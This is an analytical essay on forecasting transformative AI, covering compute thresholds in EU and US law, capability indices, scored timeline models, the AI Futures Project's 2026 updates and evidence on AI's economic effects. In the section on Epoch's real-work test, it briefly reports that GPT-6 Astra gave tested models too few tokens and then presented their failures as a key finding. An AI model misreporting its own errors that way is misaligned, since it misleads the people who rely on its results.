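Laws that single out models by their training compute are a practical test of how well compute has to predict what models can do. Article 51 of the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Such a model counts as posing *systemic risk*, and its provider has to notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it is equally capable.

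*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these rules by evaluating models, restricting access to them and fining providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. The compute threshold dates from 2023. The Act requires the Commission to update it when necessary, and experts and EU governments have urged it to do so. But *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that the Commission had not committed to a change.

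In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers who trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations to notify the government, share the results of safety tests and report how they protected the model. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. An export-control framework from the same month also used 10²⁶, but the Commerce Department abandoned it that May. California adopted the same threshold in SB 53, a law on frontier developers that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025.

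In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), the computer scientist Sara Hooker called such thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She pointed out that no government had explained why it chose 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ rather than some other number. Researchers had a poor record of predicting which abilities would appear at which scale, so nobody could tell whether a threshold was set at the right level. The thresholds also ignored inference compute, and small models were improving fast. Hooker noted, for example, that Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters easily outperformed Falcon with 180 billion.

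That example overstates the difference in compute. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, and Falcon's developers used 3.5 trillion. At six FLOP per parameter per token, Falcon took about five times as much training compute as the small Llama, although it had over 20 times as many parameters. The small Llama was still better, which supports Hooker's point.

In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, accept much of this. They say that compute correlates with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk. None of these correlations is perfect, so compute is a very crude proxy for risk. They defend it only as a first filter, to decide which models deserve a closer look. Evaluations of the model should then determine what its developer has to do.

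Compute has practical advantages for that job. A developer can estimate it before training begins, and a cloud provider can check it without seeing the model. It is hard to manipulate, because using less compute with the same methods makes the model worse. It also spares small companies, because large training runs are expensive. Heim and Koessler estimate that a run of 10²⁵ operations costs about $7 million and one of 10²⁶ about $70 million. Evaluations measure capability more directly, but they require a trained model.

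A first filter has to make it unlikely that a dangerous model falls below the line, but it doesn't have to predict what each model can do. If it catches a harmless model, the result is an unnecessary evaluation. The ceilings that Zhang and colleagues estimated are therefore more relevant here than the wide spread beneath them. Judging by those ceilings, the filter still seems to work fairly well for knowledge, but less well for mathematics. Training a model with 13 billion parameters on as much text as Llama 3 would take about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than an eighth of the EU threshold. Yet the best models of that size now solve nearly all of the hard mathematics problems.

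A fixed threshold becomes less accurate in both directions over time. As computation gets cheaper, more developers cross it. A handful of models were above 10²⁵ FLOP when Hooker wrote, but *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 165 by the end of 2028, with 81 of them above 10²⁶. Better algorithms also let models below the threshold do more. Ho and colleagues' central estimate is that algorithmic efficiency in pretraining improves 2.7-fold a year. At that rate, matching a model that took 10²⁵ FLOP in 2023 would take about 5 × 10²³ in 2026. Raising the threshold would reduce the first problem but make the second worse. Heim and Koessler acknowledge that it is not obvious whether the threshold should rise or fall.

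Hooker proposed a compute threshold set each year at a percentile of the models released, and an index that combines several measures of risk. The percentile would keep the number of regulated models manageable, but it would select the same share of models however dangerous they were. The index therefore better addresses the original objection that compute is an unreliable guide to risk.

Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pretraining compute, because fine-tuning usually added about 1% and never more than 14% in the large models they knew of. That made sense before reasoning models, but it would now leave out the reinforcement learning that makes some of them so capable. The EU's broader definition now works better. According to an introductory note to the Act, the total should include fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. It does not include the compute a model uses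 to answer its users, which a law could hardly limit before anyone has used the model.

### Measuring what models do

As training compute became a weaker guide to ability, researchers put more work into measuring what models can do. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, estimates a model's *time horizon*, the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time. It measures length by how long skilled people take to complete the tasks, which are mostly in software. Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses the method of the Rosetta Stone paper with a different numerical scale and regularly updated data.

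The two measures come from different tests but agree fairly well. Ho and colleagues fitted a line between capability and the logarithm of the time horizon, and the line explained 85% of the variation. On that line, GPT-4's capability corresponds to tasks that take a person about four minutes, and GPT-5's to tasks that take about three hours. Frontier capability rose by about 0.55 a year, roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

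Measures of output include improvements from every source, such as pretraining, reinforcement learning, better data or longer reasoning, so they can show progress in a year when the largest known training run hardly grows. They can also show differences between models that a compute total would not reveal. Claude models did better on a programming benchmark than their overall capability implied, and worse on one that involved images, while Google's Gemini models did better than expected on the images. The index has a similar weakness, because its single number for each model hides such strengths.

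Neither measure shows why a model improved, and both can be applied only to a finished model. A developer can estimate training compute months before the model is finished, and a forecaster can project it years ahead from spending and chip production.

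## Forecasts built on measured inputs, and how they have scored, 2023 to 2026

In 2023 two new models turned projections of compute into dates, and both were meant to improve on Cotra's biological anchors. Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy kept a compute requirement like Cotra's but accounted for the help that AI systems would give to AI research. Epoch used scaling laws instead of comparisons with brains.

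### AI that speeds up AI research

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, asked how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could readily automate all of them. A task counts as readily automatable if organisations would profit from handing it to AI and could make the necessary changes within a year. The model therefore tracks what AI could do, whether or not people use it.

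In Davidson's model, effective compute determines what share of tasks AI can do. As AI takes over tasks in chip and algorithm research, chips and algorithms improve faster, which raises effective compute and lets AI do still more of the research. Investors speed this up further by raising their spending much faster once AI does enough to show what it might be worth.

Davidson's central settings put full automation at 10³⁶ FLOP with 2022 algorithms, and 20% automation at 10,000 times less. Effective compute grows about 2.5-fold a year before investors react, and closing that gap at that rate would take ten years. In the model, extra investment and AI's help with research cut this to about three years, followed by significantly superhuman systems within another year, according to *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, says Davidson's additions moved the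 median date for AGI from 2053 to 2043. The model's default settings give about 2040.

Davidson still had to assume the two quantities that matter most. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) notes that the compute requirement came from the same method as Cotra's. To estimate how much more compute AI would need to automate 100% of tasks than 20%, Davidson weighed seven considerations, including how animals' behaviour changes with brain size. If going from 1% to 100% took one order of magnitude more compute instead of six, AI would automate almost no tasks until shortly before it could automate all of them. No past trend could settle how much compute this would take, because nobody had measured what share of tasks any AI system could automate.

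### Scaling laws instead of brains

Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* uses scaling laws to bound the compute that a transformative model needs. Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, who developed the framework, chose as their target a model whose scientific writing readers could not distinguish from a human scientist's. Such a model could presumably do the thinking behind the writing. But a model might do good science without imitating people so closely, so the result is closer to an upper bound than a best guess.

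Researchers at Convergence Analysis had found the derivation hard to grasp intuitively before they wrote *Now THIS is forecasting*, but the central step is short. In Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, the gap between a model's loss and the floor is also the average evidence each token gives a perfect judge trying to tell human text from the model's. A judge who starts with even odds needs ln 9, or about 2.2, units of evidence to be 90% sure. If the loss is 0.001 above the floor, that takes about 2,200 tokens.

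The scaling law that Gundlach and colleagues used for their "meek" developers, in which the loss above the floor is 1,070 × C^−0.155, gives a rough estimate of the compute this implies. To get a 5,000-token paper past a perfect judge, a model's loss has to be within 0.00044 of the floor, which would take about 10⁴¹ FLOP, the same as Cotra's evolution anchor. Epoch's framework allows for human readers being much worse than a perfect judge. If they need 50 times as much text to reach the same confidence, the requirement falls by 11 orders of magnitude, to about 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP, but no scaling law can supply that factor of 50.

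Epoch AI's default inputs gave a median arrival date of 2036 for transformative AI and a 70% chance of it arriving by 2050. Epoch warned that these figures are extrapolations, not its researchers' overall view. They also depend on the scaling laws holding far beyond the tested range. An analyst varied the unmeasured inputs and found that reasonable-looking changes delayed the median by a few decades.

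*XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* runs the model with forecasts from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), the 2022 tournament whose forecasts Hadshar had put into Cotra's model. The superforecasters' inputs give a 53% chance of TAI by 2070, compared with about 35% in Cotra's model, and the experts' inputs give 65%. When asked directly, the superforecasters gave 3.75% and the experts 16%. The gap between the chance implied by people's inputs and the chance they gave directly is wider in the Direct Approach model, which uses scaling laws, than in Cotra's, which uses comparisons with the brain.

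### How the inputs turned out

By 2025 there was enough data to score forecasts of the measurable inputs. The tournament's superforecasters badly underestimated training costs. Their forecasts imply that the largest training run of 2025 would cost about $38 million, but Epoch has estimated that GPT-4.5, released early that year, cost about $400 million to train. Cotra's forecast of $1 billion for 2025 was too high, but proportionally much closer.

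Cotra's forecast of physical compute was even more accurate. She forecast 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP for the largest training run of 2025, and Epoch estimates that Grok 4 used about 5 × 10²⁶. Her errors were in algorithms and in how fast everything would grow.

In 2025 John Crox compared the inputs to Davidson's model with Epoch's measurements, and in February 2026 Alexander used that work in an Astral Codex Ten review of biological anchors. Alexander's main point is that Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Crox puts the expected growth at 2.5-fold and the actual growth at about 12-fold. The table's last column shows how long effective compute would take to grow by ten orders of magnitude at each rate.

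| Forecast or measurement | Growth per year | Years to grow by ten orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' three inputs, multiplied together | 2.0-fold | 34 |
| Davidson's model, according to Crox | 2.5-fold | 25 |
| Cotra and Davidson, according to Alexander | 3.6-fold | 18 |
| Epoch's data, according to Alexander | 10.7-fold | 9.7 |
| Epoch's data, according to Crox | 12-fold | 9.3 |

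The two newer figures differ because they use different growth rates for physical compute. In Alexander's review, growth in spending, computation per dollar and training length multiply to 3.6-fold a year, while Crox used a fourfold to fivefold rate from Epoch's estimates for finished models. Both then multiplied by three for better algorithms.

The difference between the two older figures is harder to explain. Crox's 2.5 comes from the settings of Davidson's interactive model, and Cotra's medium-horizon settings for the years after 2025 also multiply to about 2.5. Alexander's 3.6 may include the much faster rise in spending that Cotra expected before 2025. But he also gives 3.6 for Epoch's physical compute alone, so he may have mixed up two table entries.

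The choice affects how much of the error comes from the forecast of algorithmic efficiency, though that was the largest single error either way. Alexander says that efficiency grew 200% a year instead of the expected 30%. On a logarithmic scale, that difference accounts for about three quarters of the gap between 3.6 and 10.7, but only a little over half of the gap between 2.5 and 12.

Alexander attributes Cotra's underestimate to her data, which came from image classification. Researchers had already made the simplest improvements on that easy problem, and progress on harder problems was faster. This explains only part of the error, because Cotra also deliberately lowered the measured rate. Hernandez and Brown had found a halving time of 16 months, which means growth of about 1.7-fold a year. Using that rate unchanged would have removed nearly a third of the error. The superforecasters'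 estimate of about 1.5-fold a year was also more accurate than Cotra's.

The "actual" rate is also an estimate, with a wide margin of error. If efficiency grew only 1.5-fold a year, the lower end of Epoch's newer interval, effective compute would grow about 5.4-fold a year, and growth of ten orders of magnitude would take nearly 14 years.

### From corrected inputs to a corrected date

Cotra's medium-horizon calculation gave 2045 with its original settings. If efficiency grows threefold a year, the date stays the same as long as Cotra's 1,000-fold cap on the total gain applies. Without the cap, it moves to about 2033, or to 2030 if compute also grows 3.6-fold a year from 2025.

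This broadly supports Alexander's view that correcting the assumption about algorithmic progress alone would have brought the forecast close to today's expectations. But the correction has to include the cap on that progress as well as its rate, and a date of 2033 would require a millionfold gain since 2020.

Alexander also reports that Davidson's model gives 2030 with Epoch's numbers. Those numbers alone moved Crox's result only from 2040 to late 2034. Crox also lowered the compute requirement for full automation. Crox guessed that the best systems of late 2024 could automate 2.5% of AI research tasks (plausibly 1% to 10%) and put their effective compute at about 10²⁷ FLOP. From there, Crox used Davidson's gap of six orders of magnitude to get a requirement of 2 × 10³² FLOP, 5,000 times less than Davidson's figure.

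That guess alone moved the date to 2032, further than all of Epoch's data did. Together, the two changes gave a date of late 2028. Crox then allowed for slower spending growth and averaged over several scenarios to get 2030. In the most aggressive scenario, AI would be able to do every task by the end of 2026, which clearly won't happen.

### Does the correction rescue the method?

Alexander argues that Cotra had the right structure, that AI did improve mainly through more effective compute, and that fixing one or two numbers yields a forecast that would have been remarkable in 2020. He thinks the odd anchors hardly matter, because the highest and lowest roughly cancel out, and keeping only the brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days gives almost the same date. He concedes that one bad number was enough to ruin the conclusion, and that Cotra's model gave less than a 10% chance to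 dates as early as today's median. Marius Hobbhahn had identified one cause of that overconfidence in 2022, which was that Cotra had entered the halving times for prices and algorithms as single values rather than ranges.

One critic replied that this kind of estimate works only when the forecaster roughly understands every step. If five numbers are each off by a factor of two, the errors partly cancel and the product is typically off by a factor of four or five. If one number is a guess about something nobody understands, its error can outweigh all the others. Averaging several anchors doesn't help if the method of choosing them is faulty. The critic imagined an economist who forecast 2.5% growth after giving some weight to the Second Coming and some to gifts of alien technology. A finance minister would be right to distrust that forecast, even if the economist said that the two extremes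 cancelled out and left a sensible figure.

The critic and Alexander also disagreed about whether reasoning models were among the new methods that Yudkowsky had expected. The critic thought they were, and Alexander thought they were too small a change to qualify. Another participant agreed with Alexander, because reasoning for longer soon costs more than hiring a person.

Yudkowsky objected to treating Cotra's report as the more serious work. He wrote that any institution can produce 169 pages of equations and graphs, and that the hard part is reaching a correct conclusion. He compared the difference to an engineer's bill that charges $5 for making a chalk mark on a broken machine and $495 for knowing where to put it.

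Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, remembers changing the numbers in Cotra's spreadsheet to ones he found more plausible and getting a median of about 2030. One objection was that if the same model can give 2030 or 2050, intuition must come before the model. Kokotajlo answered that working with the model had changed his intuitions, though he agreed they still played a central part.

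His example partly supports each side. The spreadsheet could not show which date was better, but it showed that the choice depended partly on growth rates, which people could then measure. The measurements supported the faster rates. Faster growth also makes the unknown requirement less important, because at 10.7-fold a year, a tenfold error in it moves the date by about one year instead of two and a half. This holds only while the growth lasts, and spending cannot keep multiplying for decades.

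However, nobody has built TAI, so nobody knows whether the requirement behind the corrected date near 2030 was right. Alexander checks the new date against what informed people now expect, and it matches, but many of those people formed their expectations by looking at the same trends. Cruder methods also give similar dates. According to the 2025 account of the AI Futures model, in about 2000 Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg each compared computers with the speed of the brain and predicted AGI in the late 2020s. If TAI arrives around 2030, that will support their method about as much as Cotra's.

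### The AI Futures Project's forecasts

The AI Futures Project has combined trends with explicit dates more often than anyone else, and it has graded its own predictions. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared AI progress with the project's April 2025 scenario, "AI 2027". On the scenario's quantitative predictions for 2025, it estimated that progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, which later data raised to about 75%. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories gave 75% even on the original data. At 65% of the predicted pace, the scenario's final stage, from fully automated coding to superintelligence, would run from late 2027 to mid-2029.

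The AI Futures Project's dates have often moved for reasons other than new data. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) reports that better modelling of automated research shifted the median date for full coding automation by three to five years, more than new evidence did. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) records that one forecaster cut the METR time horizon he thought necessary from three years to one because a new model had impressed him.

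By August the team preferred *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers, to time horizons, because nobody knows what horizon corresponds to full automation (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). They assumed that the excess of uplift over one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2, the doubling time of the excess at five months and the uplift at full coding automation at 20. The excess then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives May 2028.

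All three numbers involve judgment. Anthropic's staff surveys, corrected for one unusually strong model, implied a doubling time of about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo lengthened it, partly out of respect for colleagues who thought growth was slower. For current uplift, the surveys gave 4 and a METR study gave 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought its figures were too low. Starting from an uplift of 1.2 instead of 2 would move the date to about May 2029.

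Each forecaster then weighted the methods based on time horizons, uplift and revenue. Kokotajlo's overall median for full coding automation was November 2027, Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030. Lifland's 90th percentile was 2070, forty years later than Kokotajlo's. The forecasters used the same model and evidence, and their forecasts assumed that developers go as fast as is technically feasible.

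### The November 2026 update

Less than three months later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) changed all of these forecasts. It found that Anthropic's AI progress was about twice as fast as before, with 1.3 to three times also plausible. METR guessed that perhaps 80% of the current acceleration was due to AI. The published measure is Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations.

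In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) converted this into a 1.7-fold acceleration caused by AI, or roughly 80% of a doubling (2^0.8). In August, even Kokotajlo's settings had given less than a 4% chance of that much acceleration by November. The team acknowledged that its model had been wrong but could not firmly say why.

The new forecasts concern a *superhuman AI researcher*, roughly the point at which a company would rather keep only its AI researchers than have the best human team in the world without AI. The team reached a date in several ways:

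| Trend or method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Recent growth in AI's "research taste", or skill at choosing experiments, extended in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Growth in research uplift per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Staff's own reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
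| Full model, keeping only runs with 1.7-fold acceleration in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The full model gives a later date with the added condition that the acceleration was only 1.2-fold in May. A simple model by Davidson also gives 2027, if better software alone can sustain an accelerating loop. All the forecasters concluded that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

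All the trends in the table measure how AI performs or how much it helps researchers, rather than counting chips, dollars or text. The most important data come from inside one company. Outsiders can check an entry in Epoch's compute database, but they have to take much of METR's evidence on trust. The forecasters also had to decide which trends to extend, whether to extend them as straight lines or exponentials, and how much weight to give each result.

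Estimates of the uplift depend heavily on such choices. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked backwards from METR's finding. Algorithms account for only part of the growth in effective compute, so doubling the pace of progress through software alone requires algorithms to improve about two and a half to three times as fast. Researchers also need compute for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, accelerating algorithms two- to threefold requires labour to be four to nine times as fast, and faster still as the easy discoveries run out. Cotra estimated about tenfold, with great uncertainty, and noted that Anthropic's staff reported about twelvefold.

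Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, at first accepted similar reasoning but came to doubt it. The staff reports were emoji votes in informal polls. Even a sevenfold uplift would mean that Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best AI models. OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, and the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to use frontier AI instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that this implies an uplift of only about 1.3. The comparison understates AI's total effect because GPT-5.2 was already useful, but that does not easily explain the wide gap between 1.3 and 12.

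Tadepalli's other main explanation is growth in the compute used for experiments, which can be measured. METR found that faster growth in training compute explained little of the acceleration, but did not rule out experiment compute. If experiment compute had grown at twice its usual rate, progress would have been 1.24 times as fast with no change in how much AI helped. A company has good reason to give its researchers more compute when they become more productive, so Tadepalli expects the two causes to be about equally important. Anthropic could largely settle the question by publishing how much compute its experiments use.

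Others read the same evidence and gave different odds. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%, but not far below.

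## Whether capable systems transform the economy: the dispute in 2025 and 2026

The AI Futures Project's forecasts for 2027 concern what AI will be able to do inside a few companies, but AI counts as transformative AI (TAI) only if it changes society as much as the industrial revolution did. Anyone who forecasts TAI from chips, money and data therefore needs to know both how capable those inputs make AI and how quickly that capability changes the economy. By 2026 the speed of that change had become a separate dispute.

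### From ability to effect

Sarma and colleagues divide the path into three stages. A capability *exists* once some system has it, probably inside the company that built the system. *Deployment* comes when organisations build the system into widely used products and work routines. *Societal transformation* begins when AI has large, measurable effects on productivity, jobs, national security or relations between countries. Computer scientists usually forecast when a capability will exist, and economists usually forecast transformation. Someone who expects AGI by 2030 and someone who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 can therefore both be right.

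Some frameworks add a threshold for inputs, such as training compute. Sarma and colleagues understand why officials like such thresholds, since inputs can be easier to observe than capabilities. But they treat them only as a supplementary rule of thumb, because the same inputs can produce different capabilities, developers can game a threshold, and many of the figures are secret or hard to verify. Reasoning models and companies' growing secrecy about training support two of those objections.

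The stage that matters depends on the decision. A dangerous ability can do harm before many people use it, so Sarma and colleagues want safety measures to be based on capabilities. Policies on jobs and schools can wait for signs in the economy. Data on inputs arrive even earlier than data on capabilities, which makes them more useful for planning safety measures than for labour policy.

### Why adoption may be slow

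Electricity is the usual precedent. Before electricity, a large central engine drove a factory's machines through belts, and owners designed the whole plant around that engine. Electric power made a different kind of factory possible, but only for owners willing to redesign theirs, as Rinehart (2026) told the US Senate's banking committee in June. Sarma and colleagues estimate that productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after electricity was first adopted.

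AI could spread faster, because companies can deliver it over the internet almost instantly. ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch. But signing up is much easier than reorganising a business. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), found that adoption was growing rapidly among consumers and firms, but that most firms used AI lightly or not at all. Most of its analysis dates from June 2026.

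Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue that how fast AI changes society will depend more on human and organisational change than on progress in capabilities. They call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. In medicine, their main example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials would still take years because of regulation and safety risks. They think this delay could be shortened, and want researchers to ask how, for instance by doing more drug testing in computer simulations. Some obstacles have little to do with the technology, such as resistance to self-driving cars, which Kapoor and colleagues consider safer than human drivers.

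These examples show that bottlenecks exist, but not how long they last. The essay announces a new research organisation, STABL, to collect evidence on their duration.

Slow adoption would not necessarily rule out TAI. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor count even electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so they do not mean that AI's effects will be small. A change as large as the industrial revolution could take 40 years, but Cotra's version of TAI could not happen that slowly because it requires the economy to grow about ten times as fast as it does now.

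### The route through AI research

The opposing argument starts with AI companies, where adoption is easiest. A company that automates its own AI research does not have to wait for customers to reorganise their businesses, and its staff understand the tools and have a strong reason to use them. If better AI speeds up AI research, as in Davidson's model, abilities could rise very quickly while most firms still use AI lightly.

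The feedback explains how capabilities could advance quickly, but not how they would spread through the economy. Suppose a capability would ordinarily take ten years to develop, and the economy would take another 20 to absorb it. If automated research cuts the ten years to two, the total falls only from 30 years to 22. Very capable AI would have to shorten the other 20 as well to bring large economic effects within a few years. Sarma and colleagues think it might, by helping with its own deployment. For example, an AI system could work out how a company should reorganise, but it could not shorten the wait for a patient's five-year results.

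AI could have some large effects on society without being widely adopted. For example, a single group with a powerful system for cyberattacks could do great damage even if nobody else used AI. This would not be the economic growth that Cotra had in mind.

Kapoor and colleagues take automated research seriously but doubt that AI can do it yet. Most tests of progress towards it use tasks with easily checked answers, and they see a "growing chasm" between AI's results on such tasks and its results on open-ended work. In their first trials of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers that frontier agents produced. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed does not contradict this, because AI can speed up researchers who still supply the judgment.

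Bottlenecks can also arise inside a research company. If a project consists of equally long tasks done one after another, automating half of them can at most double its speed, and automating nine in ten can at most make it ten times as fast, because people still have to do the rest. Epoch AI has begun to list the tasks in AI research, more than 60 in six categories, and rates each from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. Repeating the ratings over time would show whether AI is starting to automate the hardest tasks. However, the ratings are Epoch's own judgments, and the first list came from a literature review and brainstorming.

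### What the output figures measure

AI's clearest effect on American output so far comes from building data centres. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist and former chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, estimated the effect with the Federal Reserve's main model of the economy. According to *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026), spending on data centres and their equipment was above its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP in the third quarter of 2026. Furman assumed that three quarters of this spending goes to imports, which leaves about 0.3% of GDP produced at home.

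| Scenario | Effect on GDP | Effect on the unemployment rate |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres alone, third quarter of 2026 | +0.3% | −0.1 points |
| Data centres and the stock market boom, 2026 | +0.6% | −0.3 points |
| Data centres alone, end of 2028, if extra spending stays at 1.6% of GDP | +0.45% | −0.25 points |
| Data centres alone, end of 2028, if extra spending grows by another 0.5% of GDP a year | +0.7% | −0.35 points |

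In the model, the central bank raises interest rates when demand is too high, which holds back other investment such as housing. Half of the effect comes from share prices, and it could reverse. If the building boom ended and AI shares lost their gains, Furman's model implies that growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the next year. Furman stresses that this is only one model. It also covers only American output, so it leaves out what imported equipment adds to the output of the countries that make it.

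None of these numbers measures how AI affects the economy once it is in use. Building a data centre adds to GDP even if nobody ever uses it. Furman left productivity gains out of his calculation, and he calls the signs of them "debatable and not large".

Useful AI should eventually raise productivity, or output per hour of work. *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* (冯, 2026), a July article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai, cites Furman's calculation that American productivity had grown by an average of 2.1% a year since the end of 2019, and slightly faster recently.

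In the same article, Furman guessed that AI had added about half a percentage point to productivity in total since 2019. Growth of 2.1% a year adds up to about 14% over that time, so AI would account for roughly a thirtieth of the rise. Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, saw no AI effect in the figures for 2024 and 2025, and said productivity growth had slowed in 2026. Carollo and colleagues also found the effect small, and thought the recent pickup in productivity probably had causes older than the spread of generative AI.

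Weak figures now do not rule out larger gains later. Furman told Yicai that some firms have temporarily become less productive because they have hired people to work out how to use AI and have not yet succeeded. Most firms have not used it on a large scale, while perhaps 10% have worked out how and gained a lot. Furman expects the others to follow, and thinks productivity growth could rise from 1.5% a year to about 2.5%, but not to the 10% that some people in Silicon Valley imagine. At 2.5% a year, output per hour doubles every 28 years, which is far too slow to meet Cotra's definition of TAI.

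### Epoch's test on its own work

Furman believes that firms use only a small part of what existing models can do. Epoch's experience suggests another reason for the small effects: much of the models' work is not yet good enough to use without correction. In November, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reported that none of the six models Epoch had tried on real tasks from its own work met Epoch's standard for employees. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score from many benchmarks.

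Epoch described its method in October, when it tested earlier models. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, list 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres, and research design. Each of the six models got its own workspace and Google account, about as much context as a new employee would get, and one attempt at each task without human help. The idea came from a smaller trial in which Anson Ho of Epoch AI tried to get AI agents to do his job. They failed every task, though Ho expected that to change by the end of the decade.

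In the October run, the two best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*) warn that this does not mean the models are 65% of the way to replacing staff, because the criteria they met may have been the easier ones. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs gave no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about those models. In general, models did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that required judgment, which fits the gap that Kapoor and colleagues describe.

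Hong and colleagues think such results may explain why AI's economic effects have grown more slowly than its benchmark scores. Someone still has to check and repair work that meets 65% of the criteria, but an employer can hand over a task entirely once AI meets all of them. The gains could therefore come abruptly, task by task, much as scores on all-or-nothing tests stay low until a model gets nearly every token right. If so, small effects in 2026 are weak evidence that the effects will stay small over the next few years.

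Epoch has already dropped basic chart-making from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that work. But removing the tasks that AI can do leaves those that models are more likely to fail, so scores on the remaining tasks will understate progress.

The test is also small, and all its tasks come from one research organisation. Epoch's staff know AI well and need no regulator's permission to change how they make charts, so their quick switch is a poor guide to how fast hospitals or banks would change. Because the models worked alone, the test shows whether they could replace an employee, but not how much time an employee could save by correcting the models' drafts.

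### Revenue and inference capacity

Some newer series come closer to measuring deployment. Revenue shows what customers will pay for AI, and Carollo and colleagues found that companies producing AI models had grown extremely fast and made up a noticeable share of US software output. Inference capacity, which has lately grown faster than total computing power, limits how much work people can give to AI. Epoch AI finds that 17% of biology preprints acknowledge using language models, nearly as many as acknowledge specialised tools such as the protein-structure program AlphaFold.

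These series come closer to measuring AI's economic effect than measures of ability do, but none measures it directly. Revenue can overstate the effect, because a firm that is still experimenting pays for AI whether or not its output rises. Revenue can also understate the effect. If a company pays $10 for work that used to cost $100, the AI developer's revenue rises by only $10, and people who use free versions add little or nothing. Inference capacity includes computation that the chips could do but may not, and a useless answer can take as much computation as a useful one. A biologist who acknowledges using a language model may have used it only to correct grammar.

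Even accurate figures on use would not show what happens to jobs. Mihov gives the example of radiology, where AI can now read X-rays and other scans. Hospitals want more radiologists because each one can handle far more images with AI, although people had expected it to make them useless. Sales of the software could have looked much the same if it had replaced radiologists.
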